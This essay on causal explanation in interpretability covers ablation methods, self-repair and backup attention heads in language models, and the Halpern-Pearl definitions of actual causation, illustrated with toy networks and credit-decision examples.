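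For example, let X be 1 for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and 0 for the neutral prompt "The building is in". In both networks, a head outputs M = 2X, and Y is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". In network 1, Y = X + 3M. In network 2, Y = X + 3M + XM, because a later block responds more strongly to the head when X is 1. Neither network has a backup for this head.

| Run | X | M | Y in network 1 | Y in network 2 |
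|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with M from the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with M from the clean run | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

In network 1, the total effect is 7 − 0 = 7, the direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the indirect effect is 6 − 0 = 6. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so it makes sense to say that the head carries six sevenths of the effect.

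In network 2, the direct effect is still 1 and the indirect effect is still 6, but the total is 9. The remaining 2 comes from the term XM, which contributes only when the input and the head both have their clean values, so it can't be attributed to either route alone.

Mueller and colleagues calculate the indirect effect by taking the output of a normal run and subtracting the output when the mediator is overridden. If the normal run is the clean one, the override damages it, and the indirect effect in network 2 is 9 − 1 = 8 instead of 6. Both numbers are correct for the intervention that produced them. If the extra term were −XM, the total effect would be 5, damaging would give 4, and restoring would give 6, which is more than the total effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* notes that researchers who use only one of the two kinds of intervention may mistake this sort of overshoot for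 an anomaly.

### What to put in a component's place

To remove a component from a forward pass, a researcher has to replace its output with some other value, such as zero or its average. Suppose a head outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers have adapted to this during training. The head carries no information about the input, but replacing its output with 0 could change the answer completely. Replacing it with its average, which is also 5, would change nothing. A claim that the answer depends on this head is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies the replacement value.

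Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several replacements for an activation. They distinguished two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers contradictory signals. Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion alone, so they asked how well the model could have performed without the component.

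Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's activation with the constant that minimizes the average loss over a set of prompts. The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. If the replacement is drawn at random, its average loss is an average of the losses from different constants, none of which is lower than the best constant's. They conclude that any additional loss from another such method must come from spoofing, because the best constant reveals no more about the input than that method's replacements do.

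Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They compared it with counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with the one from a similar prompt that uses other names. They regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier way to measure the effect of deletion when researchers can find suitable pairs of prompts, though the replacement may still contain information about the original prompt.

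| Replacement | Value inserted | Agreement with counterfactual ablation | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | Activation from a random prompt in the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | Constant with the lowest average loss | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | Activation from the prompt with other names | 1 | 88.9% |

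Agreement here is the correlation between two methods' rankings of the components, and the shares are for the median component. Zero ablation made the median component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. It also ranked the components in a noticeably different order, so the choice of method affects both which parts of a network appear in an explanation and how important they seem.

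Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how much a component's information matters across a task, but it can be less suitable for explaining a single output. On a particular prompt, the best constant may be close to the component's actual value, and the ablation will then show almost no effect. Mean ablation has the same weakness. By choosing a contrasting prompt, as in the Colosseum example, a researcher at least decides what the actual value is compared with.

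More recent work tends to recommend checking several interventions rather than relying on one replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) repeats its analysis with zeros, means, resampled activations, and random values with a matching average and spread. On the same GPT-2-small task, ordinary one-at-a-time ablation scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, while the new method's ranking of components stayed stable. The researchers draw each random replacement once and use it in both runs they compare, so that a difference between draws is not mistaken for an effect of the component.

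*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another along a particular route. It also advises combining patching with ablation, tests on new kinds of prompts, and controls that patch unrelated activations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two such controls. The researchers study prompts that show a model several examples of a rule, and patch in activations from a donor prompt that matches the target. In one control, the donor follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. In the other, they patch the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. They credit the circuit with an effect only if the matching donor restores the behaviour better than both controls do.

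### Networks in abnormal states

Critics object that ablation puts a network into states it never reaches by itself. Training shaped the later layers to handle the combinations of activations that real inputs produce, so their response to other combinations may show little about how the network normally works. *reward-lens* treats zero ablation as abnormal by design, and Li and Janson's results suggest that the distortion can be larger than the effect researchers are trying to measure.

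The dispute about attention weights was partly about which changes to a model fairly test what its output depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in 2019 that changing the attention weights while freezing the rest of the model is misleading, because the model learned the two together. When they searched only for alternative weights that were consistent with a trained model, they could change the weights much less without changing the predictions.

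Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing more typical replacement values. Kadem and Zheng note that the average activation is less likely than zero to be a value the network never encounters. However, an ordinary value can still be abnormal in combination with others. In the backup network, X = 1 and A = 0 are both normal, but they never occur together without an intervention, and this combination switches B on. Optimal ablation doesn't guarantee normality either, since its definition doesn't require the best constant to be a value the component ever takes. Researchers can also patch unrelated activations as a control. If this does just as much damage, the abnormal state is a likely explanation for the result.

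Another reply is that a counterfactual can be true even if the network's ordinary operation would never produce the change it describes. Pearl's definition of an intervention does not require that anything could cause the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a stricter notion for some causal claims, but even that notion allows physically impossible interventions, provided they can be coherently described and there is a way to determine what would follow. Ablations easily meet this requirement, since researchers actually perform them.

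This reply partly answers the objection under the dependence standard. "With this head at zero, the model would have answered 'Paris'" is faithful as a claim about that change if the experiment confirms it. The remaining question is why anyone would choose that change. An engineer who plans to delete the head to shrink the model has a good reason, but someone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary prompts may not. The objection is more serious under the history standard, where an ablation is only evidence about the normal run.

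### Counterfactual explanations by changed inputs

People subject to an automated decision usually cannot intervene inside the model, but they can ask about changes to their own data. Counterfactual explanations describe such changes, as in "You would have got the loan if your income had been £40,000." In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper describe them as answers to "why not" questions. They note that most existing methods produce a single type of counterfactual and explain only individual decisions.

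The standard method, which Wachter and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the smallest change to the input that gives the desired decision. To compare changes in different features, it divides each change by the feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results.

Suppose a credit model approves an application if the applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least £20,000. It rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, because their score is only £10,000. The model would approve the application if they earned £10,000 more or owed £5,000 less. If the typical spread is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, these changes are 1 and 2.5 times the typical spread. The method reports the smaller change, in income, and omits the change in debt.

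The explanation that the loan was rejected because of the applicant's income is true but incomplete. On Woodward's account, income is a cause of the rejection because some change to it, with everything else held constant, reverses the decision. Debt is also a cause by the same test. Applicants who want to know how to get a loan may not mind the omission, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether race was among the causes, and a list of the smallest changes that would reverse the decision cannot rule race out. A dishonest bank could choose a measure of distance that treats any change of race as large, so that race never appears in the list.

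When changing an applicant's income or address alone would not reverse a decision, but changing both would, we can treat the pair as a single cause and each feature as part of it. Any counterfactual that reverses the decision then identifies some cause, but it may also include a feature that makes no difference. An explanation that changes income, address and marital status could be correct about the combined change and still mislead an applicant whose marital status was irrelevant. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses this by requiring that the change logically guarantee a different prediction, and by keeping only sets of features from which none can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

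*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that counterfactual explanations can identify difference-makers under certain conditions. It also proposes letting people query the model a limited number of times with counterfactuals they choose. An applicant could then change only the recorded race and see whether the decision changes, regardless of how the bank measures distance. If it doesn't change, race could still affect decisions in combination with other features.

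These explanations describe changes to the model's inputs, but one change in an applicant's life may affect several inputs. Someone who takes a better-paid job in another city changes both their income and their address. Also, two models that make the same decision on every input have the same input counterfactuals, even if they compute those decisions differently.

A good counterfactual explanation also has to tell people something they didn't already know. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition inspired by counterfactual explanations, but argue that it must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could cite. Their definition therefore combines dependence with the attention to the listener that Harding and colleagues show in their example of Alice's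 trip to Rome. For example, an applicant who already knows that the model weighs income heavily may learn more from an explanation that cites debt, even if a smaller change in income would have changed the output.

Mahon and colleagues also consider why the outputs of language models are hard to explain well. Any counterfactual approach faces the difficulty that a prompt has no obvious equivalent of earning another £10,000. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Eiffel Tower" and replacing it with "building" are both small edits, but they result in different requests, and neither is clearly the smaller change. If the software samples the model's answer at random, a counterfactual question must also specify whether the random draws stay the same.

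## Backup and redundant components

In the backup network, A's value reaches Y through D, but ablating A leaves Y at 1 because B switches on whenever X is 1 and A is 0. A therefore belongs in the explanation under the history standard, but not under the dependence standard if the specified change is to ablate A alone.

### Preemption and overdetermination

In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and something prevents a second cause that would also have produced it from acting. In the backup network, A preempts B because A's value of 1 keeps B at 0. Harry Frankfurt's examples in the philosophy of action have a similar structure, in which someone stands ready to intervene but never has to.

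In overdetermination, two or more causes act together, and each is sufficient for the effect. The earlier OR gate is an example when its inputs P and Q are both 1. Ablating only one input again leaves the output unchanged, but Q is active and its signal reaches the gate, whereas the backup B is inactive and contributes nothing.

Preemption is sometimes hard to distinguish from overdetermination. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison while Jane gives him half a lethal dose. Jane's poison was neither necessary nor sufficient for his death, so we might say Julie's dose preempted it. But if Jane had given him 99% of a lethal dose, few people would deny that she helped to kill him, and there is no obvious percentage at which her share starts to count. Dyrkolbotn proposes that we presume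 a possible cause contributed unless independent evidence suggests something blocked it. We have that evidence in the backup network, since we can check that B's activation was 0.

Whether an output is overdetermined also depends on how we describe the output. Suppose two attention heads each raise the logit for "Rome" by 4, and without them "Paris" would lead by 1. With both heads, "Rome" leads by 7, and with only one it leads by 3. Removing either head alone changes the size of the lead but not the answer, so only the answer is overdetermined.

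### Chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 theory of causation counts component A as a cause of output Y even though Y doesn't depend on A. Dependence is sufficient for causation in this theory but not necessary, because one event also causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event depends on the one before it.

D depends on A, because D would be 0 if A were 0. To find out whether Y depends on D, we set D to 0 and leave everything before it unchanged. A is still 1, so B stays inactive and Y falls to 0. Y therefore depends on D, which depends on A, so A is a cause of Y. This works only because we don't infer from D being 0 that A was also 0. If we did, B would activate and Y would stay at 1.

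The argument also relies on B staying off regardless of what happens to D. Suppose we rewire the network so that B switches on when X is 1 and D is 0. Ablating D now activates B, so Y no longer depends on any component between A and Y. The same problem arises in transformers, because later heads can respond to what an earlier head adds to the residual stream. But the earlier head's output stays in the stream after the backup heads have run. If we subtract it just before the model computes the logits, the backups can no longer respond, and the logit drops. We can complete Lewis's chain by treating the output's presence at that late stage as a separate event.

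Overdetermination is harder for Lewis, since adding intermediate events doesn't help. If P and Q each send their signal to the OR gate through a relay, we can ablate P's relay as late as we like, and Q's signal will still turn the gate on. The output doesn't depend on any single event on either route. It does depend on P and Q together, so we could call the pair a cause, but Lewis's chains don't make either member a cause by itself.

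### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task described earlier, in which GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to a store and that one of them gave something away, and has to name the other. On average, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the incorrect name. Among the model's 144 attention heads, spread over 12 layers, they identified three "name mover" heads that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

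To check that they had not missed any name mover heads, they ablated all three known ones at once. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. The difference between the two logits fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found new ones that did what the name movers had done. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

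These heads are less clear-cut backups than B. Before the ablation, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied them, one preferred the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Yet the name movers did most of the copying on an ordinary run. Someone who judged them by the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly mattered.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

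Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards networks that still work when parts are missing. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this behaviour, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

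McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution, which is how much its output added to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputed the later layers.

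McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to lower the logit of the top answer at least as much as removing the layer's direct contribution would, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the logit less. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this growth in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some later feed-forward blocks had been lowering the logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

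Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models, using a broad sample of the models' training text instead of a single task. They measured self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought ablation could still identify the most important components of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and repair is usually incomplete. They were less confident about borderline components and about narrow tasks,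 where repair can be complete.

### How the logit recovers

Some self-repair comes from the model's final scaling step rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length. Suppose the components contribute a total of 100 to "Rome" before this scaling, one head supplies 5 of that, and the factor is 10. The logit is then 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. The outputs of components that support the same answer tend to point in similar directions, so removing the head also shortens the vector. If the factor falls to 9.7, the new logit is 95 ÷ 9.7, or about 9.8. The logit drops by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

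Rushing and Nanda estimated that this normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they considered the figure only a rough indication. This surprised them because they had first assumed that self-repair was deliberate. They recommend keeping the scaling factor at its original value during an ablation and avoiding replacement with zeros, which tends to change the vector's length the most.

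Self-repair can also come from neurons that cancel part of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this kind of self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest repair effect in the final feed-forward block offset at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution in over 40% of cases. When they compared prompts in another model, they found that different neurons were responsible on different prompts.

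Neither mechanism is a case of preemption, because neither includes an inactive second cause that would have produced the answer if the first had failed. The cancelling neuron was active on the ordinary run, and the drop of 3 correctly measures the head's total effect. An explanation that credits the head with 10 gets one step in the causal history right but omits the 7 that the head indirectly subtracted.

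Rushing and Nanda also discuss a third mechanism, which is closer to preemption. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, and a later head would do the job. In support of this, the backup name movers in GPT-2 start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the ordinary name movers normally read. But some kinds of head, including those that look for repeated patterns, don't seem to have backups.

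### Self-repair in newer studies

Three studies from 2026 suggest that much of what looks like backup behaviour is ordinary opposition between components. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note that a single ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one whose output changes gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on the original statement towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict at each step.

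If a component were a backup that switched on, its contribution should stay flat until the main signal became weak enough, and then rise. Instead, the contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own + slope × dose

The dose is 1 on the ordinary run, 0 halfway between the two values, and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. For example, a component with an own value of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 on the ordinary run and 1 at a dose of 0. It appears to compensate for the lower dose, but it follows the same rule at every dose.

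Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the doses in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was always there. Their results suggest this for many of the directions, but they selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. A negative slope also doesn't show that a component opposed the answer on the ordinary run. A component with an own value of 1 and a slope of −0.5 helps on the ordinary run and helps more when the main signal weakens, which makes it closer to a partial backup.

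Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition of this kind without any ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added part of it back. They leave open whether this is the same phenomenon as self-repair. The pattern can't account for the original backup heads, which were found in GPT-2, one of the two families without it.

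Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair into three parts that add up to the total. They used sentences about Mary and John, as Wang and colleagues did, and ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the weakening of heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 logits, the net response of all other heads and feed-forward blocks contributed 0.51, and the change in normalisation contributed about 0.14. Ahmad and colleagues also found a small role for normalisation, at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

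Gupta and colleagues then compared six models from the Pythia family, choosing ablations that removed the same direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. The smaller model restored more partly because it had much more suppression to release. This suggests that experiments on small models may exaggerate the problem for larger ones, but the evidence comes from one task, and even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards.

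### What tests of single components miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most interpretability methods tend to miss redundant causes because they change one component at a time and keep those that affect the output. For example, two neurons might each be enough to push a third close to its maximum. Ablating either one alone then has little effect, so a researcher could conclude that neither matters.

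Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption and says that ablation would find the main cause but not the backup. That is true if the backup only partly compensates for the loss of the main cause. In the backup network, ablating A does not change the output because B compensates fully, so the test misses both A and B.

Mueller also acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. More often, components add to an effect, and each measurably influences the logit. But researchers usually include a component only if its effect exceeds a threshold, so they may leave out several components whose effects are small individually but large together. Checking only whether the answer changed also imposes a threshold, as in the example of two heads that each add 4.

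The other problem is that dependence isn't transitive. Mueller uses an example from Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it there would have been no danger.

The same thing can happen with two attention heads, R and K. Suppose the rest of the model puts "Rome" ahead of "Paris" by 2. R lowers that lead by 3 but also activates K, which raises the lead by 3.

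| Run | R adds | K adds | Lead of "Rome" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −3 | 3 | 2 | Rome |
| K ablated | −3 | 0 | −1 | Paris |
| R ablated | 0 | 0 | 2 | Rome |

The answer "Rome" depends on K, and K's activity depends on R, but the answer doesn't depend on R. Lewis's theory would still count R as a cause of the answer, for the same reason that it counts A as a cause of Y in the backup network. This is awkward, since R only created a problem and triggered its solution. Hall's analysis of production handles this case better. The rest of the model would have been enough to put "Rome" first, so neither R nor K produced the answer.

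If a circuit diagram has an arrow from one component to a second, and another from the second to the output, the output doesn't necessarily depend on the first component. Mueller thinks researchers can assume it does only in special cases, such as when all the information passes through one bottleneck. But a circuit that leaves out every component that doesn't affect the output can miss earlier steps in the computation. A previous circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included a feature that promotes the next number, but didn't show what activated it. Mueller traced what affected that feature, rather than what affected the output, and found earlier features that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences. Mueller also found features for academic citations, which probably reflected the sample of text more than how the model counts.

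### Ablating sets and freezing components

One remedy for redundancy is to ablate components together. Ablating P and Q at the same time turns the OR gate off, which shows that the output depends on the pair. Testing every set is difficult because a network with n components has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, and each extra component roughly doubles that number.

| Sets of heads in GPT-2 small | Number |
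|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Pairs | 10,296 |
| Sets of three | 487,344 |
| Sets of four | 17,178,876 |
| Sets of eleven | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| All non-empty sets | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

At a thousand forward passes per second, testing every set of four heads on one prompt would take nearly five hours. The three name movers and eight backups total eleven heads, and testing every set of eleven heads would take about 300,000 years.

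Researchers therefore have to choose which sets of components to test. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit of 26 heads included everything the model used for the task by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing how the two performed. Matching the full model's performance without removing any heads was not enough to show completeness, because if a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either one performs as well as both. Removing random sets or whole categories of heads suggested that the circuit was nearly complete. But when they built the set to remove one head at a time, choosing each head to increase the difference between the circuit and the model, they found gaps as large as 87% of the model's original logit difference. Whether a circuit appears complete can therefore depend on how thoroughly researchers search for sets that reveal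 such gaps.

Even an exhaustive search wouldn't identify which components acted. Ablating A and B together turns the backup network off, just as ablating P and Q together turns the OR gate off. Ablating only one of the pair has no effect in either network. By this test, A and B are equally important, although B did nothing on the run. Mueller also recommends activating components that are normally inactive, but this test doesn't separate A from B either, because setting either one to 1 when the input is 0 turns Y on.

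Another remedy is to ablate a component while freezing others at their actual values, so that a backup can't respond.

| Test when X, P and Q are 1 | Backup network | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A, or P | Y = 1 | Output = 1 |
| Ablate both A and B, or both P and Q | Y = 0 | Output = 0 |
| Ablate A with B frozen, or P with Q frozen | Y = 0 | Output = 1 |
| Ablate B with A frozen, or Q with P frozen | Y = 1 | Output = 1 |

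Ablating A with B frozen at 0 turns Y off, but ablating B with A frozen changes nothing. Freezing therefore distinguishes the active component from its backup. It doesn't help with overdetermination, because freezing Q at its actual value of 1 keeps the OR gate on even if the other input is ablated.

The result also depends on which components we freeze. If we freeze D as well as B, ablating A has no effect, because A acts through D. McGrath and colleagues' direct contribution corresponds to freezing everything except the component and the output. This suits a layer that writes straight to the residual stream, but it would miss A's effect. Freezing the cancelling neuron makes the head look more important than it was. If the neuron keeps subtracting 7 after we ablate the head, the logit falls by 10 instead of 3, although the neuron was subtracting 7 only because of the head.

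Ablating A with B frozen also puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so, as with other ablations, someone who holds the dependence standard needs a reason to care about the result. One reason is that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define actual causation partly by tests of this kind.

### When leaving a component out is harmless

An engineer might reply that a component doesn't belong in an explanation meant for prediction or control if removing it changes nothing. Mueller partly agrees, and suggests that people who edit or prune models may need only the components that affect the output. Someone who plans to delete A and nothing else needs to know only that Y will stay at 1.

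The reply works less well when someone makes several changes at once. Ablating either A or B alone leaves the output intact, but ablating both removes it. Pruning every head that made no difference when tested separately could therefore break the model. Similarly, if Y is a harmful output that a developer wants to prevent, an explanation that omits A and B because neither matters by itself won't show the developer that disabling both would work.

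Predictions can also fail after a single change. The backup name movers don't all behave like the heads they replace, so a model that relies on them may perform equally well on one set of sentences and worse on another. Results may not carry over to a larger model either. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with much less precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Larger models in the family compensated for less of the damage, so a developer who concluded from the small model that retrieval heads could safely be compressed might be wrong about a large one. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately poor compression method, so their numbers don't predict how a well-compressed model would perform.

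Mueller adds that the omissions may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, tests of single components will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. The engineer's reply therefore holds for a specified change to a specified model, but it doesn't justify claiming that the omitted component played no part in the output.

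## Holding part of what happened fixed

Ablating A in the backup network leaves Y at 1, but ablating A while holding B at its actual value of 0 changes Y to 0. Some theories of causation use this kind of test to define an actual cause. On these theories, a factor can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it, if the outcome depends on the factor when we hold certain other actual facts fixed.

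The best-known definitions of this kind come from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. According to *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024), they developed the first two versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern alone proposed the third in 2015.

### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) applies to a causal model, which lists some variables and gives a rule for working out each one from the others. The four equations of the backup network form such a model. A set of variables C, with values c, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

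1. On the actual run, C has the values c and the outcome occurs.
2. There are different values c′ for C, and a set W of other variables, such that setting C to c′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

Under the second condition, variables that belong to neither C nor W respond to the change as they normally would. W can be empty, in which case the condition is ordinary counterfactual dependence. The third condition keeps irrelevant variables out of C. Without it, A together with any unrelated neuron would count as a cause of Y.

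In the backup network with an input of 1, the definition gives these results:

| Candidate | Change | Held at its actual value | Y after the change | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | X to 0 | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| A = 1 | A to 0 | B at 0 | 0 | Yes |
| D = 1 | D to 0 | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| B = 0 | B to 1 | Any choice | 1 | No |

A is a cause because we are allowed to hold B at 0. B isn't a cause, or even part of one, because the only way to change it is to switch it on, which turns Y on regardless of what else we do. So the definition includes everything on the route that carried the signal and leaves out the backup.

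This method also works for the rewired network, where B responds to D instead of A and Lewis's chains of dependence fail. When we hold B at 0 as before and set A to 0, Y falls.

Lewis's theory also counts some things as causes that Halpern's definition does not. In the earlier example of two attention heads, R lowers the lead of "Rome" by 3 and activates K, which raises it by 3. Under Lewis's theory, R is a cause of the answer "Rome". Under Halpern's definition it is not, because switching R off leaves "Rome" ahead by 2 if K switches off too and by 5 if we keep K active. K is a cause under Halpern's definition, since "Paris" would win without it.

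### Two redundant units

When P and Q are both 1, setting P to 0 leaves the OR gate on. Holding Q fixed doesn't change this, because we may only hold it at its actual value of 1. So neither P nor Q meets the second condition on its own. Setting both to 0 turns the gate off, so the pair is an actual cause and each unit is part of it.

The two earlier versions of the definition count each unit as a cause by itself. They allow W to take values it did not actually have, so we can set Q to 0, which makes the output depend on P. They limit this freedom with a sufficiency condition, which requires that the outcome still occur in the imagined circumstances when the candidate keeps its actual value. P meets this condition because the gate is on when P is 1 and Q is 0.

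The first version's safeguard was too weak. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, credits Hopkins and Pearl with showing in 2003 that it allowed too many imagined circumstances. For example, suppose an output turns on if M and N are both active, or if C is active. On the actual run, M and C are active but N is not, so C alone turns the output on. If we may imagine N active and C inactive, the output depends on M, and M counts as a cause. The 2005 version added a constraint that excludes such cases. The 2015 version excludes them more simply, because it only lets us hold N and C at their actual values.

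The versions' disagreement about the OR gate is partly about words. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under his modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, and he noted that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to such a part. An explanation that cites only P could say "P was one of two inputs that kept the gate on", which is correct under any version. Halpern knew of no convincing way to argue that his definition is the right one, and thought the most he could show was that a definition is useful.

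### Explanations that list what must stay the same

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) applies these ideas to explanations that people use to decide what to do. In its main example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings is more than 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000 and a score of 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

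The applicant would need an income of just over 100,000 to get the loan if their savings stayed at 25,000, but just over 85,000 would be enough if their savings rose with income. Both counterfactuals are true, but an applicant who hears only the lower figure might take a better-paid job, spend the savings and be refused again. Beckers therefore requires a counterfactual explanation to list which variables we hold at their actual values and which nobody may interfere with. In this case, we hold the deposit fixed, and savings must be left to follow income.

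He treats sufficient explanations, which give conditions that guarantee an output, in the same way. Savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan whatever the applicant's income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 also guarantee it, but only if the applicant does not change the resulting savings of 40,000.

Beckers then uses sufficient explanations to define an actual cause. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with no redundant parts, and at least one other value of the factor could not have taken its place. In the backup network, A = 1 guarantees that Y is 1 whatever the value of B, as long as D is left to copy A. A = 0 gives no such guarantee, so A is an actual cause, and we can show this without holding B at 0. In the OR gate, P = 1 guarantees the output and P = 0 does not, so P is a cause by itself.

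The clause about alternative values excludes some odd causes. If a fire sets off sprinklers that save a building, the fire and the working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives. But without a fire, the building would have survived whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the definition does not count the fire as a cause of its survival. It treats R, the head that created a problem and triggered its solution, in much the same way.

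### How the choice of variables changes the result

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. Her rejection doesn't depend on either her gender or her credit alone, because the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her if she had been a man, and would still have rejected her for being a woman if her credit had been good.

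Their model includes a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice did not fail one, because she never had one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit score is not a cause, whichever facts we hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that an account based on production gives the same answer, since her credit score never influenced the decision.

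Now suppose we describe the same bank using only gender, credit and loan as variables. The rule becomes "approve men with good credit", which gives every applicant the same decision as before. This description has no failed check to hold fixed, so neither gender nor credit is a cause by itself. Halpern's definition makes the pair a cause instead. Alice's credit is now part of the cause of her rejection, although the bank hasn't changed.

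The same thing happens in the backup network if we leave out B and D and write Y as "A or X". A is then no longer a cause, because Y stays on when we switch off A and hold X fixed. An interpretability researcher who treats a whole layer as one component may therefore get a different result from one who treats each head separately.

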